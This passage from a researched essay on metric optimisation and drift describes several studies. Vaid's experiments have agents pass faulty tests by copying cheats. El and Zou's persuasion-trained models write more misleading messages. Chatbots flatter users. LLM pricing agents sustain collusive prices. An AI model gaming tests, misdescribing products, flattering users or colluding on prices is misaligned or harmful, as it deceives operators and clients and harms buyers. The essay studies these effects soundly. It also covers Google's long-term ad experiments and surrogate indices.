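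OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

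OpenAI had thus added a previously unmeasured value to its training target. The improvement is large, and the A/B figures come from real conversations. But if the company used similar scores to train and test the model, the results may overstate the change, as approval did in April, because training and testing would both miss flattery that the scores fail to recognise. Independent tests are more reassuring about GPT-5's treatment of people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

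In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted, and introduces new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Newer models still flatter users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend after 2024. Counting arguments can miss the lavish praise that made HH notorious, but the models' scores for praise and agreement showed no significant trend either.

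Researchers usually run such tests through a model's API, the connection that software developers use, whereas most people use an app with its own system prompt. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two routes for four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As the title indicates, results from one route may not hold for the other.

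### The value of a returning user

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It adds that OpenAI tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People do return partly because it is useful, but Cheng's participants were also more willing to return to a chatbot that had flattered them, and a return rate doesn't separate the two reasons.

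The commercial pressure grew after the April episode. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", and one goal in a linked memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports. The stated priorities included speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday. Personalisation can make a chatbot more helpful, but it also increased inappropriate agreement in Meta's tests.

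Unlike a social network, OpenAI has a financial reason to discourage long, aimless conversations with subscribers, because every answer costs money to produce. Advertising weakens that reason, since ad revenue tends to rise with use. With or without advertising, the company gains when people return, and it competes with other chatbots for the same users. The incentive to flatter therefore remains, although users' dislike of excessive flattery and the risk of another public embarrassment limit it.

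OpenAI could measure the incentive's strength from its own records, which now include sycophancy scores and return rates for the candidate versions in its A/B tests. If, among equally capable versions, the more flattering ones regularly have higher return rates, choosing by return rate will keep favouring flattery, and the company would have to correct for it at every launch.

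## AI systems that compete for buyers and copy one another

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update because it did not want a flattering chatbot. An operator that is getting what it wants has no such reason to stop. A petrol station owner, for example, is satisfied with pricing software that raises the station's profit by charging drivers more.

A target metric is poor if raising it leaves the operator worse off overall, by the operator's own standards. The operator then has a reason to fix it once someone points out the damage. Other metrics serve the operator well and leave out only the harm to other people. Measuring that harm informs the public but gives the operator no reason of its own to reduce it, so the reason has to come from someone else.

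Competition often protects customers, because they can leave if they get a bad deal. For example, two competing news apps served their readers better than one. But this protection weakens when competitors' systems adapt to one another.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a simulated market. The programs sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period they set their prices at the same time, and each received only its own profit as a reward. They could not communicate, and nobody had designed them to cooperate.

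The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every price *a* it could charge in every situation *s*, where the situation was simply the two prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging *a* in situation *s*. After each period the program updated the entry it had just used:

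new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the estimate, and δ (0.95) sets how much the next period's profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest entry.

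Because the situation includes the rival's last price, a program can learn to answer a price cut with a cut of its own. Once it does, the rival's entries for undercutting fall, because one period of high profit leads to several of low profit.

The researchers measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

π̄ is the average profit per seller after the programs have settled down, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ the profit if a monopolist set both prices. In the basic market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and gives each seller a profit of 0.223, while the monopoly price is about 1.93 and gives 0.337. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. At 85%, the average in the combination that the researchers studied most closely, each seller earns about 0.320, or 44% more than under competition.

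To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both sellers are charging 1.78, a cut to 1.58 raises the cutter's profit by about 10% in that period, according to the model's formulas. The rival then drops its price to around 1.54, and prices usually take five to seven periods to recover. Overall, the cutter loses about 3%. More than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

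High prices depended on the programs giving weight to later profits. When that weight, δ, was cut to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and most of that remaining gain could come from the coarse set of available prices. Adding sellers also helped buyers somewhat, but the gain was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Once the programs had settled, a better response to its rival would have raised a program's profit by only 0.2% on average. But at the midpoint of the settings tested, settling took 850,000 periods, which would be about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, however, and programs that had already learned with one rival adapted to a new one in less than a tenth of the time.

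### German petrol stations

There is evidence of a similar effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the reported prices to study what happened next.

Stations don't announce when they adopt such software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. Two of them describe the method in a summary (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The researchers used four measures, including the number of price changes per day and the speed of response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

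Well-run stations might adopt software sooner and also earn more, so simply comparing adopters with other stations would mislead. The researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They argued that a head office encourages new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station.

Adopting the software raised stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software did more than predict demand. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% relative to areas where none had.

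In Assad and colleagues' 2021 working paper, margins started to increase only about a year after both stations in a two-station area had adopted pricing programs. The average increase was 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The delay and the stations' responses to rivals are both consistent with programs gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

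The evidence has gaps. The working paper's data end in December 2018, so for most areas they cover only about six months of higher margins. The researchers inferred which stations used the software and knew little about how it worked. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations shared a supplier, prices may have risen because the same program set them all, without any learning between rivals. Assad and colleagues stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or brand. Margins may also rise only when many stations adopt the software. In Sweden, where only a handful of stations used AI pricing between 2021 and 2023, margins at those stations were somewhat lower on average.

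A station owner who bought the pricing software in 2017 made a defensible decision. A three-month trial would have shown no effect on margins, and nor would a longer one if the station across the road still set prices by hand. By 2019 a large brand could have seen in its own accounts that margins had risen most where its competitors also changed prices many times a day, but it would have had no commercial reason to object.

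### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that banning programs that punish rivals would not be enough to prevent high prices. A regulator might consider such a ban because many economists reserve the word "collusion" for schemes that reward high prices and punish cuts.

In the simplest version of the model, two sellers compete for a buyer who takes the cheaper offer. The first seller uses a no-regret program, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. The second seller then chooses a fixed mix of prices and never reacts to the first.

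For example, suppose the product costs nothing to make and the buyer will pay up to €10. The second seller charges €4 on a random half of days and €10 on the rest. The first seller could charge €3.90 and sell every day, or charge €9.90 and sell on half the days. The higher price earns more, an average of €4.95 a day, so the first seller's program learns to charge €9.90. The second seller earns an average of €2 a day, and the buyer pays an average of €6.95. If the second seller had charged €9.80 every day, the first would have learned to charge €9.70 and taken every sale.

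Neither seller threatens the other, yet both earn far more than they would under competition, where the price would fall close to zero. Numerical results in the paper suggest that a seller who chooses the mix well can raise the average price to at least 74% of the monopoly price, although the proven guarantee is much lower.

The model assumes that the buyer always buys, however high the price, and that the first seller sticks with its program. The outcome also depends on which programs the two sellers use together. If both use common no-regret programs in this simple market, prices converge to the competitive level. An inspector who approved each seller's program separately could therefore miss the problem.

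### Language models that set prices

Simple programs learn slowly, which was a good reason to doubt that they would raise prices in practice. This matters less for language models, which firms can use without further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed two copies of GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit while setting prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Prices were well above the competitive level within 300 periods.

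The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version told the model not to take actions that would undermine profitability, and another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher with the first version, and the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. A shop owner could write either sentence without thinking about competitors.

The models also wrote plans for their next period. When the researchers replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model set substantially higher prices. Such plans can therefore raise prices, but they are probably only part of the explanation, because just 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

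The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. According to Fish and colleagues, several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. This doesn't show that the tools have raised fares, since real airlines face more competitors and less predictable demand than the simulated sellers did.

Buyers can use AI too, but this may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

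### What competition law covers

Firms that agree to fix prices break the law whether or not they use software. Software that reaches high prices without an agreement is a harder case. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that courts have read the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, as requiring an express agreement. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not break competition law in most countries.

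Plaintiffs have more grounds for a claim when competitors share a supplier. In 2022 and 2023 they filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, an American company that makes rent-pricing software, claiming that it had helped landlords coordinate to raise rents.

By 2026 American enforcers were also warning firms that they must understand their own software. Fish and colleagues quote a speech by Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department: "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech makes ignorance a riskier defence, though it doesn't change what counts as an agreement.

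Calvano and colleagues, and Clark and Ershov, suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets and look for strategies that punish price cuts. Testing programs this way is more practical than testing human managers, because a regulator can run a program thousands of times. But such a test would miss the sellers in the €4 and €10 example. A rule based on high margins would catch them, but it might also penalise firms whose margins are high for other reasons.

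### Training models to win an audience

Operators can also optimise models for persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played 20 readers with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose one. Training then made the first model more likely to write messages like the winner. The reward was the audience's approval, as it was when ChatGPT became more flattering. In the version shown below, the first model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

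El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new items. In a tie, each would get 50% of the choices, so the table shows the gain as points above 50. They used a larger model to check for false claims.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
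| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Each row pairs results from the same model and training method, unlike some pairings in the paper's abstract. Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

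The evidence is much stronger in some rows than in others. The rise for Qwen's social media posts is about 32 extra misleading posts in 1,024. For Llama's sales pitches it is about three in 1,024, which is smaller than the difference between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches. Even if each of those three pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would account for only 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, so a seller could probably discard the misleading pitches and keep nearly all of it.

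The title refers to an essay that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two equally matched sellers both train their models. Each again wins half the sales, but customers now read more false claims, and if only one seller stops training, it loses business. El and Zou did not run such a contest over several rounds, so this escalation is a prediction.

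The results also depend on how the simulated readers are described. When El and Zou described them by age, income and education instead of life stories, the gains in win rate remained. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric still increased, but false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average.

Only one test used real people instead of the simulated audience. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which closely matches the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made pitches more appealing. But the participants didn't buy anything, so they never found out whether a case was really silicone. Real customers can return goods and write reviews, which might make deception less profitable. The two models are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently.

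Whether the win rate is a poor metric depends on the seller. A shop that relies on repeat customers, or fears a lawsuit for deceptive advertising, loses by misdescribing its goods, but a seller who will never meet the customer again may lose nothing. A false death toll in a post about a bombing brings the account's owner extra attention and mostly harms other people.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

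AI systems can also change one another's behaviour without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Most of the agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

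Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. An automatic system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that difference could be because certain problems are easier to cheat on, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. Planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was much higher than 7%, probably because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents that read that sentence cheated before seeing any other agent's work, compared with 4 of 68 that didn't.

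The agents read the shared record, copied from it and added to it, which created a feedback loop even though the models' parameters stayed fixed.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably keep other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, which no honest solution does. Agents also copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted.

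Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Differences between the problems may explain part of this gap, since only the first cheater was planted. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

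Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The effect lasted longer in teams.

Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An operator would therefore need to test its own combination of model and task with other agents' work visible, because testing one agent alone would miss most of the problem.

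Unlike the 200 small launches, each cheat broke an explicit rule and was wrong at the time. The operator's decision to accept code that passed the visible tests was reasonable until honest agents began reporting that one test was faulty.

This metric is poor in the sense defined earlier, because an operator who wants working software gets code that merely passes a test. But if the operator is paid for each task that passes and a client discovers the faults later, the metric suits the operator and harms the client.

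An operator that wants working code can follow Vaid's advice and accept a solution only after it passes hidden tests. It should also make sure warnings reach the team early. When an honest agent warned about a cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted.

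## Google's experiments on the slow effects of advertising

The same people use a search engine every day, and if an advertisement on Google wastes someone's time, they are less likely to click on the next one. Google earns money from those clicks, so its search advertising team had a financial reason to look for damage that builds up slowly. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how the team learned to measure it in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They also presented the work in a conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015).

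### Learning to ignore ads

Suppose someone searches for a plumber and clicks on an ad. If the ad leads to a local plumber with clear prices, they will probably trust the ads next time. If it leads to a shop selling bathroom tiles, they may scroll past the ads next time. Google's team calls a fall in people's general tendency to click on ads "blindness" and a rise "sightedness".

A short A/B test misses most of this change. People enter the test with habits they formed under the old ads, so at first they click on the extra ads with the same trust. But the extra ads tend to be worse, because the best ones were already on the page, and people gradually come to trust ads less.

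For example, a search engine shows 2,000 ads per 1,000 searches. People click on 3% of them and each click earns $1, so revenue is $60. A new version shows 3,000 ads, of which people click on 2.2%. That makes 66 clicks, a gain of 10%. As people learn that the ads have got worse, however, clicks eventually fall by 15%. Suppose the loss after *t* days is

15% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

| Days with the new version | Clicks lost through learning | Revenue per 1,000 searches | Change from $60 |
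|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $66.0 | +10% |
| 14 | 3.1% | $63.9 | +6.6% |
| 56 | 9.1% | $60.0 | 0% |
| 90 | 11.7% | $58.3 | −2.8% |
| Long run | 15% | $56.1 | −6.5% |

A two-week test would measure an average gain of about 8%. The loss begins in the ninth week, when everyone has the new version and there is no comparison group left to measure it against.

### Showing both groups the same ads

Hohnhold and colleagues found that running the test for longer and watching the gap between the groups was not enough to measure the effect of learning, because the gap also changes with the season and with updates to other parts of the system. These changes can be larger than the effect of learning. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for them with a statistical model, so it changed the design of the experiment instead.

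The first design has three periods:

1. Both groups see the old ads, so that analysts can check that the groups behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees the new ads while the other continues with the old ones.
3. Both groups see the old ads again. This is the post-period.

In the post-period both groups see the same kind of page, so any difference in clicks beyond chance comes from what people learned during the previous three months. In the example, people who had always seen the old ads would click 60 times per 1,000 searches, and those returning from 90 days of the new ads would click 53 times, 11.7% less. Analysts need to compare the groups early in the post-period, because people who see better ads again may regain their trust.

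The drawback is that the team learns nothing until the three months are over. The second design gives a result every day. Google recognises browsers by their cookies, small files that a website stores on a person's device. One group of cookies gets the new ads throughout. Each day, the system also draws a fresh random sample from a large pool of cookies that normally get the old ads, and gives it the new ads for that day only. The team then calculates

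learning by day *t* = clicks by people who have had the new ads since day 0 − clicks by people who have them only on day *t*

Both groups see the new ads on that day, in the same season and with the same updates, but only one has had time to adjust to the ads. On day 90 of the example, the long-exposed group clicks 58.3 times and the fresh group 66 times, again a difference of 11.7%.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. People's tendency to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same speed in all ten cases. Because the speed is shared, analysts can estimate the final level before people reach it. By day 90 in the example, 77.7% of the learning has happened, so dividing 11.65% by 0.777 gives the full 15%.

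The estimate will be too low if people keep learning longer than the curve implies. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music streaming service, in which the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year.

### What people learned from

People's learning depended on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant an ad was to the search and how good the page it linked to was. Google can measure both in a short test, so the team built a model that predicts the long-run change in clicks from short-run measures.

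Each data point for this model required a study of about three months, so the team had very few. They chose simple models that people could interpret, partly because complicated ones can fit a small dataset by accident. The models worked for many changes to which ads appeared, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, and the measured learning could be an artefact of studying them. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that there is no reason for such a bias to vary with the quality of the ads. They also ran control experiments and checked that larger changes in the ads produced larger changes in behaviour. This is a good defence of the claim that people learned, though the size of the effect could differ for people who delete their cookies.

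The finding does not imply that fewer ads are always better. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a 2017 experiment on a search engine with nearly 3 million users, half of whom saw fewer prominent ads for two months. Those who saw the usual number were more satisfied. An ad for a new local business may be more useful than the ordinary result it displaces, so the right number of ads depends on how useful the next one would be.

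### A new score for ads

The team used its model to create a new launch metric, which combined the immediate gain measured in a short test with the predicted change in people's willingness to click. In the example, a team proposing more ads would see a 6.5% loss (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935) instead of a 10% gain.

Google also changed how it chose individual ads. In 2011 it altered the auction that ranks them, to allow for the long-term effect of showing each one. In a slide deck from 2019 that became evidence in an American antitrust trial, Google (2023) gives the score as

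bid × predicted click rate − β

where β is a "blindness" cost. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 16* (2023), Adam Juda, who helped to create the score, testified that β is larger for low-quality ads and that an ad scoring below zero does not appear, even if nobody else wants the space.

Suppose the tile shop bids $4 a click and has a 1% chance of a click, so showing its ad should earn 4 cents. If β is 6 cents, the score is −2 cents and the ad isn't shown. A plumber bids $2 and has a 5% chance of a click, so showing that ad should earn 10 cents. If its β is 3 cents, the score is 7 cents and the ad is shown.

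On smartphones, where the long-term effects were strong, Google reduced the number of search ads by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. The 2019 deck describes a later package of changes, "Melting Pot", which also cut the number of ads sharply. Revenue per thousand searches fell a lot at first and took several weeks to recover, so a team that judged the package after two weeks would have rejected it. Total revenue took several months to recover, and people searched about 0.4% more.

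Adding ads after a successful two-week test was defensible when no one could yet measure learning. Once Google had the results of its long studies, judging such a change by two weeks' revenue alone would have been a mistake.

### Users who leave and advertisers who pay

The comparison of long-exposed and fresh users includes only people who still use the service. Suppose a music service starts playing an ad between songs, and 150 of 1,000 listeners leave because of it. If the other 850 eventually click on ads as often as listeners in the comparison group, the long-run effect per listener is zero, but total clicks are down by 15%.

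Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar case in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, using click records from 41,768 users. The ads raised clicks in the first week and had almost no long-run effect on clicks per active user, yet they reduced the total value the service could expect from its users. The researchers propose estimating clicks per active user and the share of users remaining, multiplying the two for each future day, and adding up the results. They added the user departures to the data themselves, so the simulation shows how the mistake can happen but not how common it is.

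Deleted cookies cause a different error, because someone who deletes theirs looks like a new user but still remembers months of bad ads. In Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), which covers another long experiment, analysts also checked the results using only cookies and user IDs older than the experiment. This excludes people who merely look new, but the remaining group may not be typical.

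Long studies are also expensive. Juda testified that the ads quality team at one time made a few hundred launches a quarter, far too many to give each one a three-month study.

An experiment that randomises users also can't measure how advertisers react, because the same advertisers pay for clicks from both groups. This matters because raising β to protect users from bad ads can also make good ads more expensive. In the example, a plumber with no competitors pays the lowest bid that would keep the score at zero, which is a β of 3 cents divided by 5%, or 60 cents a click. Raising β to 4 cents raises the price to 80 cents.

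Most launches by Google's ads quality team (AQ) changed prices a little. *How should AQ think about Pricing?* (2023), an internal Google document from January 2018, raises a concern about how these changes "stack up over time". Advertisers might move their budgets elsewhere over several quarters or years, too slowly for Google to connect the loss to any launch. The team had a model for users' blindness to ads but none for advertisers' response to prices. One colleague commented: "The drift in prices is also somewhat reinforced by our current approval process." The process favoured launches that raised revenue per thousand searches, and higher prices raised that revenue.

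This is optimisation drift at a company that had already corrected for one slow effect. The same colleague noted that prices would change even if Google did nothing, because advertisers come and go, so some of the price change was data drift.

The long-run metric then became a target itself. Google's *Why Leaning on AQ to deliver +20% LongTerm-Rasta RPM* (2023), an internal document from November 2018, describes a goal of raising long-term revenue per thousand searches by 20% a year. To avoid counting gains that would not last, the team typically deducted 20% for advertisers' limited budgets and often 50% from pricing launches for advertisers' reactions. With both deductions, a measured gain of 1% would count as 0.4%. But the document's author thought Google was probably still showing low-quality ads in place of better ones, and reported that ads were taking an ever larger share of clicks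 on the pages where they appeared. The author was arguing that the goal was unrealistic, and so had a reason to stress the difficulties. Even after subtracting revenue lost to ad blindness, the metric still measures revenue and leaves out any harm to users that doesn't change how they click or search.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

Other companies face the same problem with outcomes such as subscriptions and return visits. Many use the surrogate index, a method by Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang. It has three steps:

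1. In past records, find how short-run measures *S*, such as clicks and visits in the first two weeks, predict the long-run outcome *Y*, such as revenue after a year. The prediction is h(S) = E[Y | S].
2. In a new A/B test, calculate h(S) for each user after two weeks.
3. Subtract the average for the old version from the average for the new one. The result is the estimated long-run effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The test must be properly randomised. Surrogacy must hold, meaning that once an analyst knows a user's short-run measures, knowing which version the user had does not improve the prediction of the outcome. Comparability must also hold, meaning that short-run measures predict the outcome in the new test just as they did in past records.

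The search engine example violates surrogacy. In past records, people who click on more ads probably bring in more revenue over the following year, because they shop more. An index based on clicks would therefore predict higher long-term revenue from the 8% gain in the two-week test. But two people with the same number of clicks can bring in different revenue later if one of them has been seeing worse ads. Adding a measure of ad quality to *S* would help, and Google's model relied on such measures. Google also had the advantage of learning the relationship from long experiments instead of ordinary records, where people with more free time, for example, tend to be more active both now and later.

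Comparability fails when the system changes what a short-run measure means. When the recipe website from the beginning first ranked pages by how long readers stayed, a long visit may have meant that someone was cooking the dish and would return. A year later, it may mean that they were scrolling past a family story to find the ingredients. An index based on the first year's records would still count every extra minute as a sign of loyalty, and it may become less accurate as the operator uses it to choose more launches. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) also warn that fixed substitutes for long-term value can become outdated, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a paper from Pinterest.

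Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Clicks on Pinterest's posts were a good sign for sustained use when compared with each user's past activity, but a bad sign when measured per post shown. Saving posts was a good sign on both measures.

### How well the predictions work

The method has had successes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reported that estimates based on more than a month of data were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months.

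Netflix's results are more mixed. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared launch decisions based on the index with decisions based on two months of data in 200 tests. The two-month results supported 79% of the launches the index recommended, and the index identified 65% of the launches those results supported. This is compatible with the 95% agreement between early and later decisions at Netflix, because most tests give no reason to launch. For example, if 20 of 200 versions deserve a launch, the index finds 13 of them, misses 7 and wrongly recommends 3 or 4 others, so it is right about 95% of the time. Two months may also be too short to reveal the slowest effects.

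Longer experiments give more reason for caution. Sigerson and colleagues report that in the Pandora experiment, many methods that relied on ordinary records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. They also describe a test in which Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, but an operator concerned about drift should expect them from this kind of change.

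The most direct recent test of the assumptions used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. Customers' spending and similar outcomes fluctuated a lot from day to day, while the difference between the two versions being tested changed more steadily. The researchers therefore predict the long-run difference directly. They find past experiments whose early results resemble those of the new one, then use the later results of those experiments to estimate how the difference will develop. With 20 days of data, this method predicted the effect on day 55 better than versions of the surrogate index that used the same daily averages.

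This approach no longer requires individual users to behave alike in every experiment, but it assumes that new experiments resemble the old ones overall. It also needs a large collection of long experiments, which few companies have. Day 55 would be too early to detect what happened at Facebook. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. An operator that relies on predictions still has to run some long experiments, because each launch can make the old ones a poorer guide to the current system.

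## Separating changed behaviour from changed membership

Google's comparison of long-exposed and fresh users left out people who had stopped using the service. Omissions like this make it harder to tell why an average has changed. If posts on a platform get angrier over a year, the same people may have changed (adaptation) or different people may now be posting (selection), and the average alone can't distinguish the two. A new ranking might undo adaptation, but it would not by itself bring back calm people who have left.

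### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published a formula in 1970 that separates the two:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the trait, here the percentage of a poster's posts that are angry. z̄ is its average over all posters at the start, and Δz̄ is the change in that average.
- w is relative growth, meaning a poster's or group's size at the end divided by its size at the start. It is 0 for someone who leaves.
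- w̄ is the average of w, or the growth of the whole platform.
- Δz is the change in a poster's own z.
- E is the average over everyone present at the start.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which equals E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive if people with a high z tend to grow more than others.

The first term is selection and the second is adaptation. The new average weights each poster in proportion to their growth, so it equals E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, leaves the two terms.

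In this example, half the posters are calm and half are heated:

| | Calm group | Heated group |
|---|---|---|
| Angry posts at the start (z) | 20% | 60% |
| Relative growth (w) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Change in angry posts (Δz) | +5 points | +5 points |
| Angry posts at the end | 25% | 65% |
| Share of posters at the end | 40% | 60% |

The average rises from 40% to 49%. Since w̄ is 1, the two terms are:

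selection: (0.8 × 20 + 1.2 × 60)/2 − 40 = 4 points

adaptation: (0.8 × 5 + 1.2 × 5)/2 = 5 points

The second term gives more weight to people whose share has grown. If only the heated group had changed, by 10 points, adaptation would be 6 points instead of 5.

However, treating each group as a single unit can hide selection inside it. Suppose each group has 100 people. Twenty people who never posted anything angry leave the calm group, so the average for the other 80 rises from 20% to 25%, although none of those 80 has changed. Twenty newcomers, 90% of whose posts are angry, join the heated group and raise its average from 60% to 65%. Every figure in the table is the same as before, but turnover now accounts for all 9 points. An operator therefore needs to do the calculation for individuals.

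### Newcomers and leavers

A newcomer has no earlier behaviour to compare with, so the individual version of the formula needs an extra term. Economists face the same problem when new plants enter an industry. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, treat an industry's productivity as a weighted average over its plants. This average can rise because plants improve, because the more productive ones expand, or because new plants open and less productive ones close.

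Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split the change in such an average into three parts:

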